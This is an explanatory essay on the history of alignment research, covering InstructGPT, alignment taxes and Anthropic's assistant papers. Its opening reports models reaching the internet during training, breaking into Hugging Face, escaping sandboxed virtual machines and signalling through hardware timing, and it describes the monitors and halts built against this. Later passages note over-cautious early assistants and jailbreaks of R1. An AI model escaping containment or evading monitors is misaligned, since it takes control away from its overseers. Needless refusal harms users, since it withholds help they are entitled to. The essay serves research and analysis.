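In 2026 OpenAI took the opposite approach and cut live internet access from all frontier model training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that on September 20 an unreleased model got online during a training run through a misconfigured DNS server, a machine that translates web names into addresses. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days. Two months earlier, models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI also disclosed an outside security test in which a setup error gave its models internet access,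 and the fictional target shared its name with a real website.

In October OpenAI ended live web access in all frontier training. Its models now search and browse a stored copy of the web. The company based the decision on the state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and will keep the restriction until it has better safeguards. *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the research setting differs from the one customers use, partly because models in development may not have finished their safety training.

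OpenAI then had teams of its strongest models attack the new defenses. According to Constantin, some combined several software bugs to escape the small virtual machines meant to contain them, and others passed signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware. In 2021 the researchers had mentioned only in passing that a capable enough system could get around its restrictions, and five years later OpenAI's own models were doing so. The company found no easy escape that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it does not know about.

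In November, OpenAI described its precautions more fully in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Monitors automatically stop a training job if they detect that the model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a halt, which cuts off a research job's output within 35 seconds.

The 2026 policy largely follows the 2021 principle, since it keeps models offline until someone can show that access is safe. But the timing suggests that incidents prompted the change more than a steadily rising standard of proof. In the September incident, the model got online through a configuration error. This is evidence that models had become so good at finding such errors that the old reassurance about their weak capabilities no longer applied, but not that permitted browsing had caused harm.

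Using a stored copy of the web would prevent a model from editing Wikipedia to support its answers, but the model could still quote pages just as selectively.

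## InstructGPT, 2022

On January 27, 2022, OpenAI made its InstructGPT models, which were trained with human feedback, the default on its API, the paid service that gives other companies' software access to its models. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), this was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product. Ouyang and colleagues published the paper describing the method in March. The paper's models have the same name and learned from the same human feedback, but through a slightly different training method, so the paper's measurements are a good but imperfect guide to the models customers used.

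GPT-3 was trained to continue text from the internet rather than to do what a user asks. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

### Forty contractors and the customers' prompts

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They chose people who did well on a screening test of whether they noticed sensitive text and ranked answers much as the researchers did. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models on a web page called the Playground, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. The team took at most 200 prompts from any one user and tested the models only on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training.

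About 46% of these prompts were requests for a piece of writing, and another 11% were for brainstorming. Classification and question answering, which most academic benchmarks test, made up only about 18%. At least 96% of the data was in English.

The training data included about 13,000 prompts with example answers and 33,000 with ranked answers. The team used 31,000 customer prompts without human labels for reinforcement learning, since the reward model scored the answers. They trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three because larger reward models were sometimes unstable.

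Labelers producing InstructGPT's training data prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these are what they "really care about".

### What the labelers preferred

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger.

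The team checked two ways this comparison might have been unfair. Customers had written the test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team also used prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. It also hired new contractors, who had produced none of the training data, to grade the outputs. The results were similar both times. Using new graders partly addresses Ziegler and colleagues' worry about letting the same labelers train and grade a model, though the new contractors came from the same two suppliers.

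InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 on tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should use only information in the prompt. The rates were 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3, pooled across models of different sizes.

The evidence from TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions, is less clear. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results they call the improvement in human ratings "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. In the acknowledgments, they thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that its automatic scoring exaggerated the gains.

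InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, and about as many when it didn't. Bias, measured with pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as "he" or "she", hardly changed. An unbiased model should assign both sentences the same probability, but when told to be respectful, InstructGPT favored one more strongly, which counts as more bias on this measure.

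Some of InstructGPT's remaining mistakes can be traced to the feedback. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many factors to predict the result. The team suspects that it hedged because they had told labelers to reward humility. InstructGPT also accepted the false premise when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and offered the theories of "some experts". The training data contained few such questions.

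### The cost of the training

Ouyang and colleagues report costs in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs a million billion operations per second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 of these units and the RLHF run took 60. Training GPT-3 in the first place had taken 3,640. As shares of the original training, that is

$$\frac{4.9}{3640} \approx 0.13\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{60}{3640} \approx 1.6\%.$$

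These shares cover only computing. OpenAI's August 2022 blog post *Our approach to alignment research* also reports about 20,000 hours of human feedback, or roughly ten people working full time for a year. Jan Leike, who led the InstructGPT team with Ryan Lowe, later estimated the total cost, including the labelers and the researchers' own time. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay written after the release of ChatGPT, he makes a "pretty rough" guess that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. He also thinks most of the expense would have been the same for a model ten times larger, so the share should fall as models grow, as Christiano had wanted in 2017.

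Ouyang and colleagues conclude that investing more in the alignment of existing models is currently "more cost-effective than training larger models". Their reason is that labelers preferred a small model trained with human feedback to a GPT-3 model over 100 times larger without it, even though OpenAI had spent far less on the feedback than on training the larger model.

The InstructGPT paper says this holds "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution". That qualification matters because the small InstructGPT was far behind the large GPT-3 on public benchmarks. With a few worked examples in the prompt, it scored 27.7 against 39.9 at translating French into English, and 56% against 79% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. A customer who needed French translated would have been better off with GPT-3, but most of OpenAI's customers wanted help with writing and brainstorming,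 where a model that doesn't follow the request is of little use, however capable it is otherwise.

The conclusion is also rightly limited to "right now". The first round of feedback on a model that had never learned to follow instructions should bring the easiest gains, and OpenAI described "a lot of low-hanging fruit". The experiment can't show how much later rounds would help.

The same result could also support spending more on both fine-tuning and training larger models. Cheap fine-tuning turns a large model's knowledge into something customers will pay for, which makes training the next large model more attractive.

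### Lost performance, and how the team recovered it

RLHF also made the models worse at some tasks, and Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax. They reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, where higher is better:

| Test | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
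|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | None | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | A few | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | None | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | A few | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| French to English translation | None | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English translation | A few | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | None | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
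| HellaSwag | A few | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

For each small training batch, the team calculated one adjustment from the reward and another from predicting pretraining text, and applied both. It used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote. Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not keep the model from forgetting. In tests on the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the normal strength did not fully restore the scores on DROP and SQuADv2, and the reward fell sharply.

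With examples in the prompt, mixing pretraining data into the reinforcement learning recovered about three quarters of the loss on DROP and translation and all of it on SQuADv2. Without examples, it recovered only 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP. Supervised fine-tuning alone had already lowered that score to 15.8, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "we don't have to compromise on GPT‑3's capabilities", as measured by academic tests. That claim is too strong, and the paper itself lists DROP, SQuADv2 and translation as areas where InstructGPT still lagged.

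The remedy doubled the training time, so the team used more computing to reduce the loss in performance. This was a good trade because the whole run took under 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. The InstructGPT paper also warns that pretraining text can bring back bad behavior that it contains.

The InstructGPT paper says that a technique with a high alignment tax "might not see adoption", and it calls its results good news for RLHF as a low-tax technique. In 2018, Leike and colleagues had wanted aligned training to be economical for the same reason.

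By 2022 OpenAI had some evidence about how people choose between aligned and unaligned systems, which Leike and colleagues had not offered. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that about half of the API's traffic was already going through InstructGPT before it became the default. Leike told Fortune (2022) that test customers much preferred it even though it did somewhat worse on some academic benchmarks. These customers had little reason to mind a lower score on DROP, since few of them were using the API for anything like it. Most of them got a better product from the aligned model, so for them the alignment tax was negative.

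By August 2022, OpenAI had learned that some customers found InstructGPT much less creative than the original models. It hadn't noticed this difference from public tests.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike suggests a better measure, the extra computing the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax by the same counting is $3 \times 10\% = 30\%$, though the essay gives 40% because it counts the first answer as an extra. He separates this performance tax from the cost of development and from delay. For GPT-3, he writes, the steps from collecting prompts to final evaluation took about nine months, and OpenAI later cut this to about three by reusing code and data.

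### Alignment taxes in 2025 and 2026

Recent research often uses the term "safety tax" for the ability a model loses when developers train it to refuse harmful requests. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it through the change in reasoning performance,

$$\Delta_r(\theta;\theta_0) = \mathcal{J}_r(\theta) - \mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0),$$

where $\mathcal{J}_r$ is the model's performance on reasoning tasks, $\theta_0$ stands for its parameters before safety training and $\theta$ for its parameters afterwards. A negative $\Delta_r$ means the model has paid a tax.

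The tax can be large. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, an open model trained to reason step by step before answering, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions in two ways. One dataset used a short fixed thought followed directly by a refusal, and the other used long reasoning.

| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
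| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After training on long safety reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals lowered the model's reasoning performance by 31 percentage points, leaving it worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training. A plausible explanation is that these examples taught the model to stop thinking early. If so, the drop came more from the crude examples than from safety itself. Training on the long examples lowered performance by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

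Training that was supposed to improve only reasoning also raised the rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. Developers who add new abilities to a safe model may have to make it safe again, and lose some capability again in the process.

Other studies found smaller losses or ways to avoid them. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that training on one safety dataset left reasoning about as good as before, while training on two others made it noticeably worse, especially on hard mathematics contests. It also reports better results from reinforcement learning than from imitation. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) presents LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, as a way to avoid the loss.

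The same method can also affect two models very differently. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), stronger alignment lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems from 82 to 66, but an 8-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 57 to 55. Both models improved on TruthfulQA. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that the available remedies reduce the alignment tax, but a slight loss in performance remains.

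The 2022 finding that a model can be aligned with little loss of capability has held up, but only for developers who choose their data and method well. Most of the later work also concerns refusals, which InstructGPT did not learn. InstructGPT's small loss came from training a model to be more helpful, which is a different task from training it to refuse some requests.

### Capability or alignment

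Companies had long fine-tuned models on human data to make better products. Ouyang and colleagues write in a footnote that the usual purpose of this practice is a model that performs well on "a company's specific use case", while their own purpose is to advance the alignment of general-purpose models.

The case for calling the result alignment starts from what GPT-3 could already do. Two of the researchers spent an hour each writing an introduction to put before every prompt, so that GPT-3 would act as if it were following instructions. With the winning introduction, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT 71% of the time instead of 85%. In the reward-score units of the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap shrank from

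$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73 \qquad\text{to}\qquad \ln\frac{0.71}{0.29} \approx 0.90.$$

An hour spent writing a prompt, with no training, closed about half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, so GPT-3 must have had much of the ability before the training. OpenAI says the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing and data of pretraining. InstructGPT also followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, although the feedback contained very little of either. The feedback seems more likely to have taught the model to do what people ask than to have taught it French. The paper defines alignment as acting on the user's intentions, so learning to do what people ask counts as alignment.

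One argument that human feedback increases capability is that people get little use from an ability they cannot access. A customer who asks for a story and gets three writing assignments has a less capable tool than one who gets the story, regardless of the first model's underlying abilities. The team compares the effect of human feedback to that of a hundredfold increase in size, which is widely considered a way to increase capability. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told VentureBeat that work on alignment "will only keep increasing the capability, intelligence, and scope of our neural networks".

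Some safety researchers warned of the same connection. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) contains a checklist for judging whether a project improves safety more than it speeds up AI in general. It lists "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness" as general capabilities, so InstructGPT's main result would count against the project. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from human feedback, includes the researchers' answers to such a checklist about their own work. They hoped that better RLHF would help with hard-to-specify tasks such as alignment research, but conceded that better reward models might bring capability gains, "hastening existential risk".

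Common tests don't separate alignment from capability very well either. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), scores on about half of AI safety benchmarks, including those for alignment and truthfulness, closely track general capability. A model can score higher on these benchmarks just by becoming more capable.

InstructGPT's gain was in both alignment and capability. It can reasonably be called alignment when the question is whether a model does what its user wants. It was also a gain in the power of AI systems, since people could do more with the same pretrained model. The footnote doesn't change this, because it distinguishes projects by their purpose, and a company that cared only about sales could have collected the same data, followed the same steps and ended up with the same model. The capability gain is also broader because it applies to a general-purpose model instead of a single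 product.

The labelers' preference for InstructGPT is mainly evidence of usefulness, while the drop in invented facts is good for both usefulness and safety. Refusing harmful requests would have been a gain for safety alone, but the researchers had not trained InstructGPT to do that. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) makes the general point that work can advance alignment in one sense and be counterproductive in another.

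### Easier misuse

Ouyang and colleagues write that making models better at following users' intentions "also makes them easier to misuse", for instance to produce convincing misinformation or abuse. Their experiments bear this out. They asked the 175-billion-parameter models to complete sentences and scored the results for toxicity with an automatic tool, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
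|---|---|---|
| Be polite and respectful | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.29 | 0.40 |

InstructGPT followed instructions to be inoffensive or offensive better than GPT-3 did, and the difference was larger for offensive instructions. At 6 billion parameters, the score under the offensive instruction was 0.26 for GPT-3 and 0.51 for InstructGPT.

In an example from the paper's appendix, the researchers asked both models how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 answered with more questions, such as how to get out of paying for a car. InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee. GPT-3's failure to understand requests had prevented some misuse, and human feedback removed that protection.

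The researchers call their models' tendency to obey harmful requests "perhaps the greatest limitation" of the models. It arose because they had labelers put helpfulness first during training. They write that the same method could teach a model to refuse, which they planned to try next. They had waited because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context, since someone might want toxic text to train a program that detects it, and because a model might also learn to refuse innocent requests.

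Until then, OpenAI relied on measures outside the model. It reviewed customers' applications before they went live, filtered unsafe outputs and monitored for misuse. Leike told Fortune that someone could very easily teach the system to be more racist or sexist. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reports his view that the model could be used for disinformation because it followed instructions, and that this showed the need for guardrails.

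Work by Huang and colleagues suggests that the researchers were right about refusals. Training on 1,000 short refusals cut harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8% and took ten minutes on eight processors. But it also weakened the model's reasoning, which severely affected other users. Some of the refused requests may have been fairly innocent, since one test question asks for a Spanish swear word. The experiment measured what a model will do when asked, but not how often people ask for harmful things or succeed in using the answers.

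Ouyang and colleagues also list areas where developers should use language models "only with great care, or not at all". These include medical diagnosis, law enforcement, political advertising, classifying people by protected characteristics such as race, and deciding who gets credit, a job or housing. This risk differs from misuse, because a hospital with good intentions could still harm patients by relying on a model that makes things up.

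The broader-impacts section does not mention lost jobs. This is surprising, because four of the paper's authors also wrote the 2020 summarization paper, which warned about unemployment. The warning had since become more relevant, because the technique had gone from summarizing Reddit posts to doing writing tasks for paying companies.

### Whose preferences the model learned

Earlier papers in the series had raised the question of whose preferences a model should follow. Ouyang and colleagues answer it more specifically than any of those papers, by listing the people who had influenced their model.

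The labelers had the most direct influence. They were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. To save money, the team usually had only one person label each comparison, so it often could not tell where people would disagree.

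The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and answered their questions, so the model also reflects OpenAI's preferences. Customers influenced it through the prompts they sent, but they may not want what their own users want. The paper's example is a company that wants people to spend as much time as possible on its platform. For most of the project, OpenAI chose its customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which biased the group toward people in the employees' networks.

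The authors do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. They write that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, and suggest models that different groups could adjust to their own values. They also think that the preferences of labelers from a minority group should perhaps count for more when a text mainly affects that group. These ideas would help with disagreements about tone or politics, but the authors note that one group's model can still affect everyone else. For example, a model adjusted to the values of people who enjoy harassing others would be well aligned with its users but could harm the people they harass.

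The paper concedes at the end that the choice of whom to align these models to will strongly affect whether they do more good than harm. The team had just released a commercial product that reflected its own choice.

### Open release, restricted access or an API

Ouyang and colleagues consider three ways to give people access to such models, and find a problem with each. If a developer releases a model openly, harmful uses are hard to limit without regulation. If only the few organizations that can afford to train large models may use them, most people have no access to the latest technology. If the owner offers a model through an API, many people can use it, and the owner can ban certain uses, cut off customers who break the rules, and limit how much text anyone can generate, which makes mass misinformation harder. But this reduces transparency and brings "increased centralization of power",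 because one company sets all of these limits.

OpenAI sold access through an API, so the researchers were describing a drawback of their employer's business. Ashurst and colleagues had suggested that researchers might prefer to name risks that don't threaten their employers, and this passage is a counterexample. However, the criticism is mild. The researchers don't propose any outside check on the provider's decisions, and they don't mention that the provider earns money from the arrangement, which could affect whom it cuts off.

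Events in 2025 made the choice harder. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek openly released R1, a reasoning model that matched the benchmark performance of OpenAI's o1, then sold only as a closed product. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which automatically generated prompts got past R1's safeguards every time, and another in which fine-tuning made R1 harmful more easily than it did R1's base model. These findings support the 2022 warning about open release. An API provider can respond to such attacks by changing the model or banning the attacker, but the developer of an open model can't recall copies already downloaded.

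The same research also shows a benefit of openness. Huang's team, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, downloaded three reasoning models, retrained them and measured how their safety changed. Outsiders could not have done this with a model they could reach only through an API that didn't allow retraining. DeepSeek's release also weakened the argument that API access keeps powerful abilities under control. Once a comparable open model exists, users banned by one company can switch to it, so the provider's rules protect the public mainly from people who don't bother to switch. But the rules still apply to everyone who stays, so power over ordinary users remains centralized.

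### What OpenAI wrote about competitors

Ouyang and colleagues do not address rival developers in their discussion or broader-impacts sections. The closest they come is their argument about adoption, which concerns competition between methods. They do not ask whether making aligned models more useful will lead companies to hurry.

OpenAI's Sutskever told VentureBeat that "from a simple market perspective", the safer and more aligned models were doing much better. In August 2022 OpenAI wrote that it hoped to inspire "others in the industry" to invest more in aligning language models and to raise users' expectations about safety. It also wanted every developer of artificial general intelligence to use the world's best alignment techniques. In these statements, OpenAI presented alignment as good practice for other developers to adopt. It did not mention that a rival who copied the method would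 also get a better product, even though it had just described its own customers' preference for InstructGPT.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike writes that if several companies have equally capable models, customers who lose performance to one company's alignment work have a reason to move to a less aligned competitor. Switching between APIs is easy, so even a 10% alignment tax might be too much. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He notes that the products also differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not have been the reason.

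By this argument, competition threatens alignment by making companies unwilling to pay for it, and the remedy is to make alignment cheaper. InstructGPT suggests a second effect that Leike does not discuss. Its alignment training had a negative tax for most customers, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt it quickly, and the published paper explained how. Customers who rewarded OpenAI for a more helpful model would also reward competitors for one, but they had much less reason to pay for protections that mainly benefit other people, such as a refusal to write propaganda.

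## The Anthropic and DeepMind assistant papers, December 2021 to December 2022

OpenAI trained InstructGPT to be helpful and put off teaching it to refuse. Anthropic and DeepMind worked on both at once, so their papers include some of the earliest measurements of what a model loses when trained to be harmless. Anthropic also claimed that alignment training improves large models, which was a stronger claim than OpenAI had made.

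### A general assistant as a test case

Researchers had mostly studied alignment in narrow systems or in theory, because nobody had a general-purpose AI to work with. By December 2021 large language models could attempt almost any task involving text, and Askell and colleagues thought that anyone able to work on alignment directly now needed "a good excuse for not doing so". Because users can ask a general assistant anything, it can fail in many ways, so testing it gives a fairly full picture of which alignment problems remain unsolved.

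"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" defines an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant attempts the task, asks for missing details and redirects a badly conceived request. An honest one gives accurate information, is right about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and does not overstate its abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive language and politely declines to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. An agent that helps its user commit fraud is not aligned by this definition, but could be by the one in Leike and colleagues' 2018 agenda. The paper concedes that the three criteria are ambiguous and can conflict.

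Their first method needed no human feedback. Two of the researchers wrote 14 imaginary conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They put this text in front of every question. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing anything, but the models often avoided harmful behavior.

A prompt that long takes up space the user might need, so the team also trained models to behave as if the prompt were there. They call this context distillation. With $C$ for the prompt, $X$ for other text, $p_0$ for the original model and $p_\theta$ for the model in training, they minimize

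$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the same divergence as in the KL penalty. This differs from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 expects 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on that list does not expect 64 straight away. Context distillation aims for the first kind of behavior.

The team tested seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On two sets of Python programming problems, the prompt made the smaller models worse and the two largest (13 billion and 52 billion parameters) noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered accuracy at every size, though changing how the questions were formatted had a much larger effect. Askell's team warned that stronger methods than prompting might still reduce performance.

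The paper also reports that models learned graded judgments, such as which of several summaries is best, much better from comparisons than from imitation, but that comparisons gave little advantage on yes-or-no judgments. The team thought others might use this finding to improve AI capabilities "without regard for safety", but published it because they believed safety depends on understanding how and why these systems work.

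They also worried that developers might treat progress on alignment as "an excuse for carelessness". Elsewhere in the paper, they argued that if researchers kept failing to align current models, this would support more cautious norms for building and deploying larger ones. By the same logic, success would weaken the case for caution, which is fairly close to the carelessness they feared.

### "Almost all NLP evaluations"

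Four months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to models of the same seven sizes. Crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In one task they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other they tried to provoke bad behavior (red teaming) and chose the more harmful reply. Most of the experiments used about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

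Anthropic's researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data, and workers agreed with the researchers about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's summarization project.

According to the paper's abstract, this training "improves performance on almost all NLP evaluations", where NLP stands for natural language processing. The introduction asks whether alignment training compromises the capabilities of large models, and answers with "an almost-categorical no". The evidence comes from seven tests:

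- MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects
- Lambada
- HellaSwag
- OpenBookQA and the easy and hard versions of ARC, which ask school science questions
- TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports "severe" alignment taxes for models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, which got worse after the training. The two largest models improved on every test except TriviaQA when they received the questions without examples. With a few worked examples in the prompt, they did about as well as before the training.

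The results for programming were similar. The team gave the usual conversational training, which contained almost no code, to models already fine-tuned on Python. The large models then solved modestly more of the problems in HumanEval, where a model completes a function from its description. Adding a couple of code examples to the original model's prompt worked slightly better.

Both results suggest that the training, like InstructGPT's, mainly made existing abilities easier to reach. Worked examples show a model what kind of answer a question calls for, and RLHF seems to have taught much the same thing. The way the reward grew during training fits this explanation. Suppose training has moved the policy a small distance $\delta$ from its starting point. The KL divergence grows with the square of that distance, while the reward grows in direct proportion to it:

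$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx a\,\delta^2, \qquad \Delta r \approx b\,\delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta r \approx \frac{b}{\sqrt{a}}\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}.$$

Bai and colleagues observed that, for much of training, a model had to move roughly four times as far in KL divergence to double its gain in reward. They speculate that while this relation holds, training only concentrates the model on things it could already do.

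Factors other than size may have contributed to the contrast between small and large models. Workers had judged replies almost entirely from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model had seen little text like the small models' output. The layout of the multiple-choice questions also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. Large models did not always improve, either. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's scores had fallen on reading and translation tests, which were not among Anthropic's seven.

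Bai and colleagues conclude that experiments on small models alone could have been misleading, and that alignment researchers may need models close to the best available. A laboratory that accepts this has a safety reason to train models as large as its competitors'. The paper does not discuss how that would affect competition between laboratories.

### How the claim has held up

Later evidence supports a weaker version of the claim, that careful training does little harm to a large model's abilities. In 2023 OpenAI wrote of GPT-4 that RLHF "does not improve exam performance (without active effort, it actually degrades it)". *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) quotes this line and describes a 2024 study in which scores on factual tests fell as the strength of the RLHF reward rose. That fits the exception in 2022, since TriviaQA tests the recall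 of facts. In the paper's own experiments, however, reasoning models recalled structured knowledge better than their base models did. These models were trained to reason, so the result is weak evidence about human feedback.

Researchers still treat the alignment tax as a problem in 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes a loss of factual recall or creativity as the usual result of training for safety and helpfulness. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) lists general knowledge, reasoning, code and mathematics among the abilities that models lose, and reports that training on a filtered subset of the preference data reduces the loss.

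*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests a different method, which adds text about AI behavior to a model's pretraining data. Average benchmark scores fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, though factual knowledge and instruction following stayed about the same. The researchers call this a "minimal safety tax" and see it as no clear reason to forgo the method. Anthropic had reported a gain from its own method in 2022.

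Later results fit poorly with the threshold of 10 billion parameters. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, an 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU score stayed at about 60% under stronger alignment, although by Anthropic's account a model of that size should have lost points. Huang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on short refusals, and it lost 31 points on reasoning tests. The choice of training data seems to matter at least as much as size.

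Benchmarks can also miss a loss altogether. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) cites several studies in which models produced less varied language and ideas after preference training. A multiple-choice test can't detect this because each question has one right answer, but someone asking for ten story ideas would notice.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

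Training for harmlessness did make models less helpful to people, which the seven tests also did not measure. When crowdworkers judged only helpfulness, they preferred models trained purely to be helpful over models trained to be both helpful and harmless. Bai and colleagues expect that "caution may cut into model performance on the margin", a much weaker claim than the one in the abstract. In one comparison, however, the model trained for both goals did better. Workers preferred it over professional writers 56% of the time, and preferred the purely helpful model over them only 51% of the time. The researchers attributed this to the writers' prompts, which were mostly easy and differed from workers' usual conversations.

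Early versions of the assistant were so cautious that they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team traced this to how it had collected its data. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and scores very well for harmlessness, while helpfulness takes much more skill. Workers in the red-teaming task also chose the more harmful reply at each step, so conversations continued from bad answers. The model learned what to avoid but was rarely shown a good response to a harmful request.

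The researchers wanted the model to act more like a "hostage negotiator", who explains what is wrong with a request and tries to talk the person out of it. They partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and they advised other teams to have workers choose the better reply instead. Developers still have this problem. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), a little safety data barely lowers scores on standard benchmarks, but too much makes models refuse innocent requests that resemble harmful ones.

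The conflict also appeared in the reward models. One trained only on helpfulness did far worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and the reverse was also true. To train on both, the team added the two losses, with a weight on the second:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpful}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model and by only 1.5% for the largest. This is good evidence that larger models handle competing goals better, but it comes from models that judge replies, not from the assistants that write them.

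### Adoption, shared data and other developers

Bai and colleagues argue that aligned models are easier to use and deploy, so there is "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment". They claim to have the kind of economical method that Leike and colleagues asked for in 2018.

As with InstructGPT, the commercial argument is stronger for helpfulness than for harmlessness. A developer could please its users slightly more by training a model only to be helpful, though the team found such models far easier to misuse. Fear of scandal or lawsuits might still persuade a company to add harmlessness training, but the paper's results give no reason to expect that this would make customers happier.

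The paper discusses other developers' conduct more directly than OpenAI's papers do. Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons, promised to release the harmlessness data later, and complained that other alignment researchers did not usually share theirs. It called user privacy "one ostensible reason for secrecy". It warned that the whole field could become less safe if alignment became tied to "commercial moats", meaning advantages that rivals cannot copy. It recommended sharing alignment data openly and keeping it separate from commercial data.

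The researchers also suggest that an independent organization could collect people's preferences. They object that private companies now make these choices opaquely, under structures that "grant power to financially interested parties". This criticism applies to Anthropic's own work, since Anthropic is a private company.

The researchers see no way to use alignment data for harm. But in the next section they write that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can "flip the sign" and get a harmful one, as Ziegler's team did by accident in 2019. A public list of which replies are more harmful would save such a person most of the work. Shared data would also help rival companies build more attractive assistants. The researchers do not weigh this effect against the benefits to safety.

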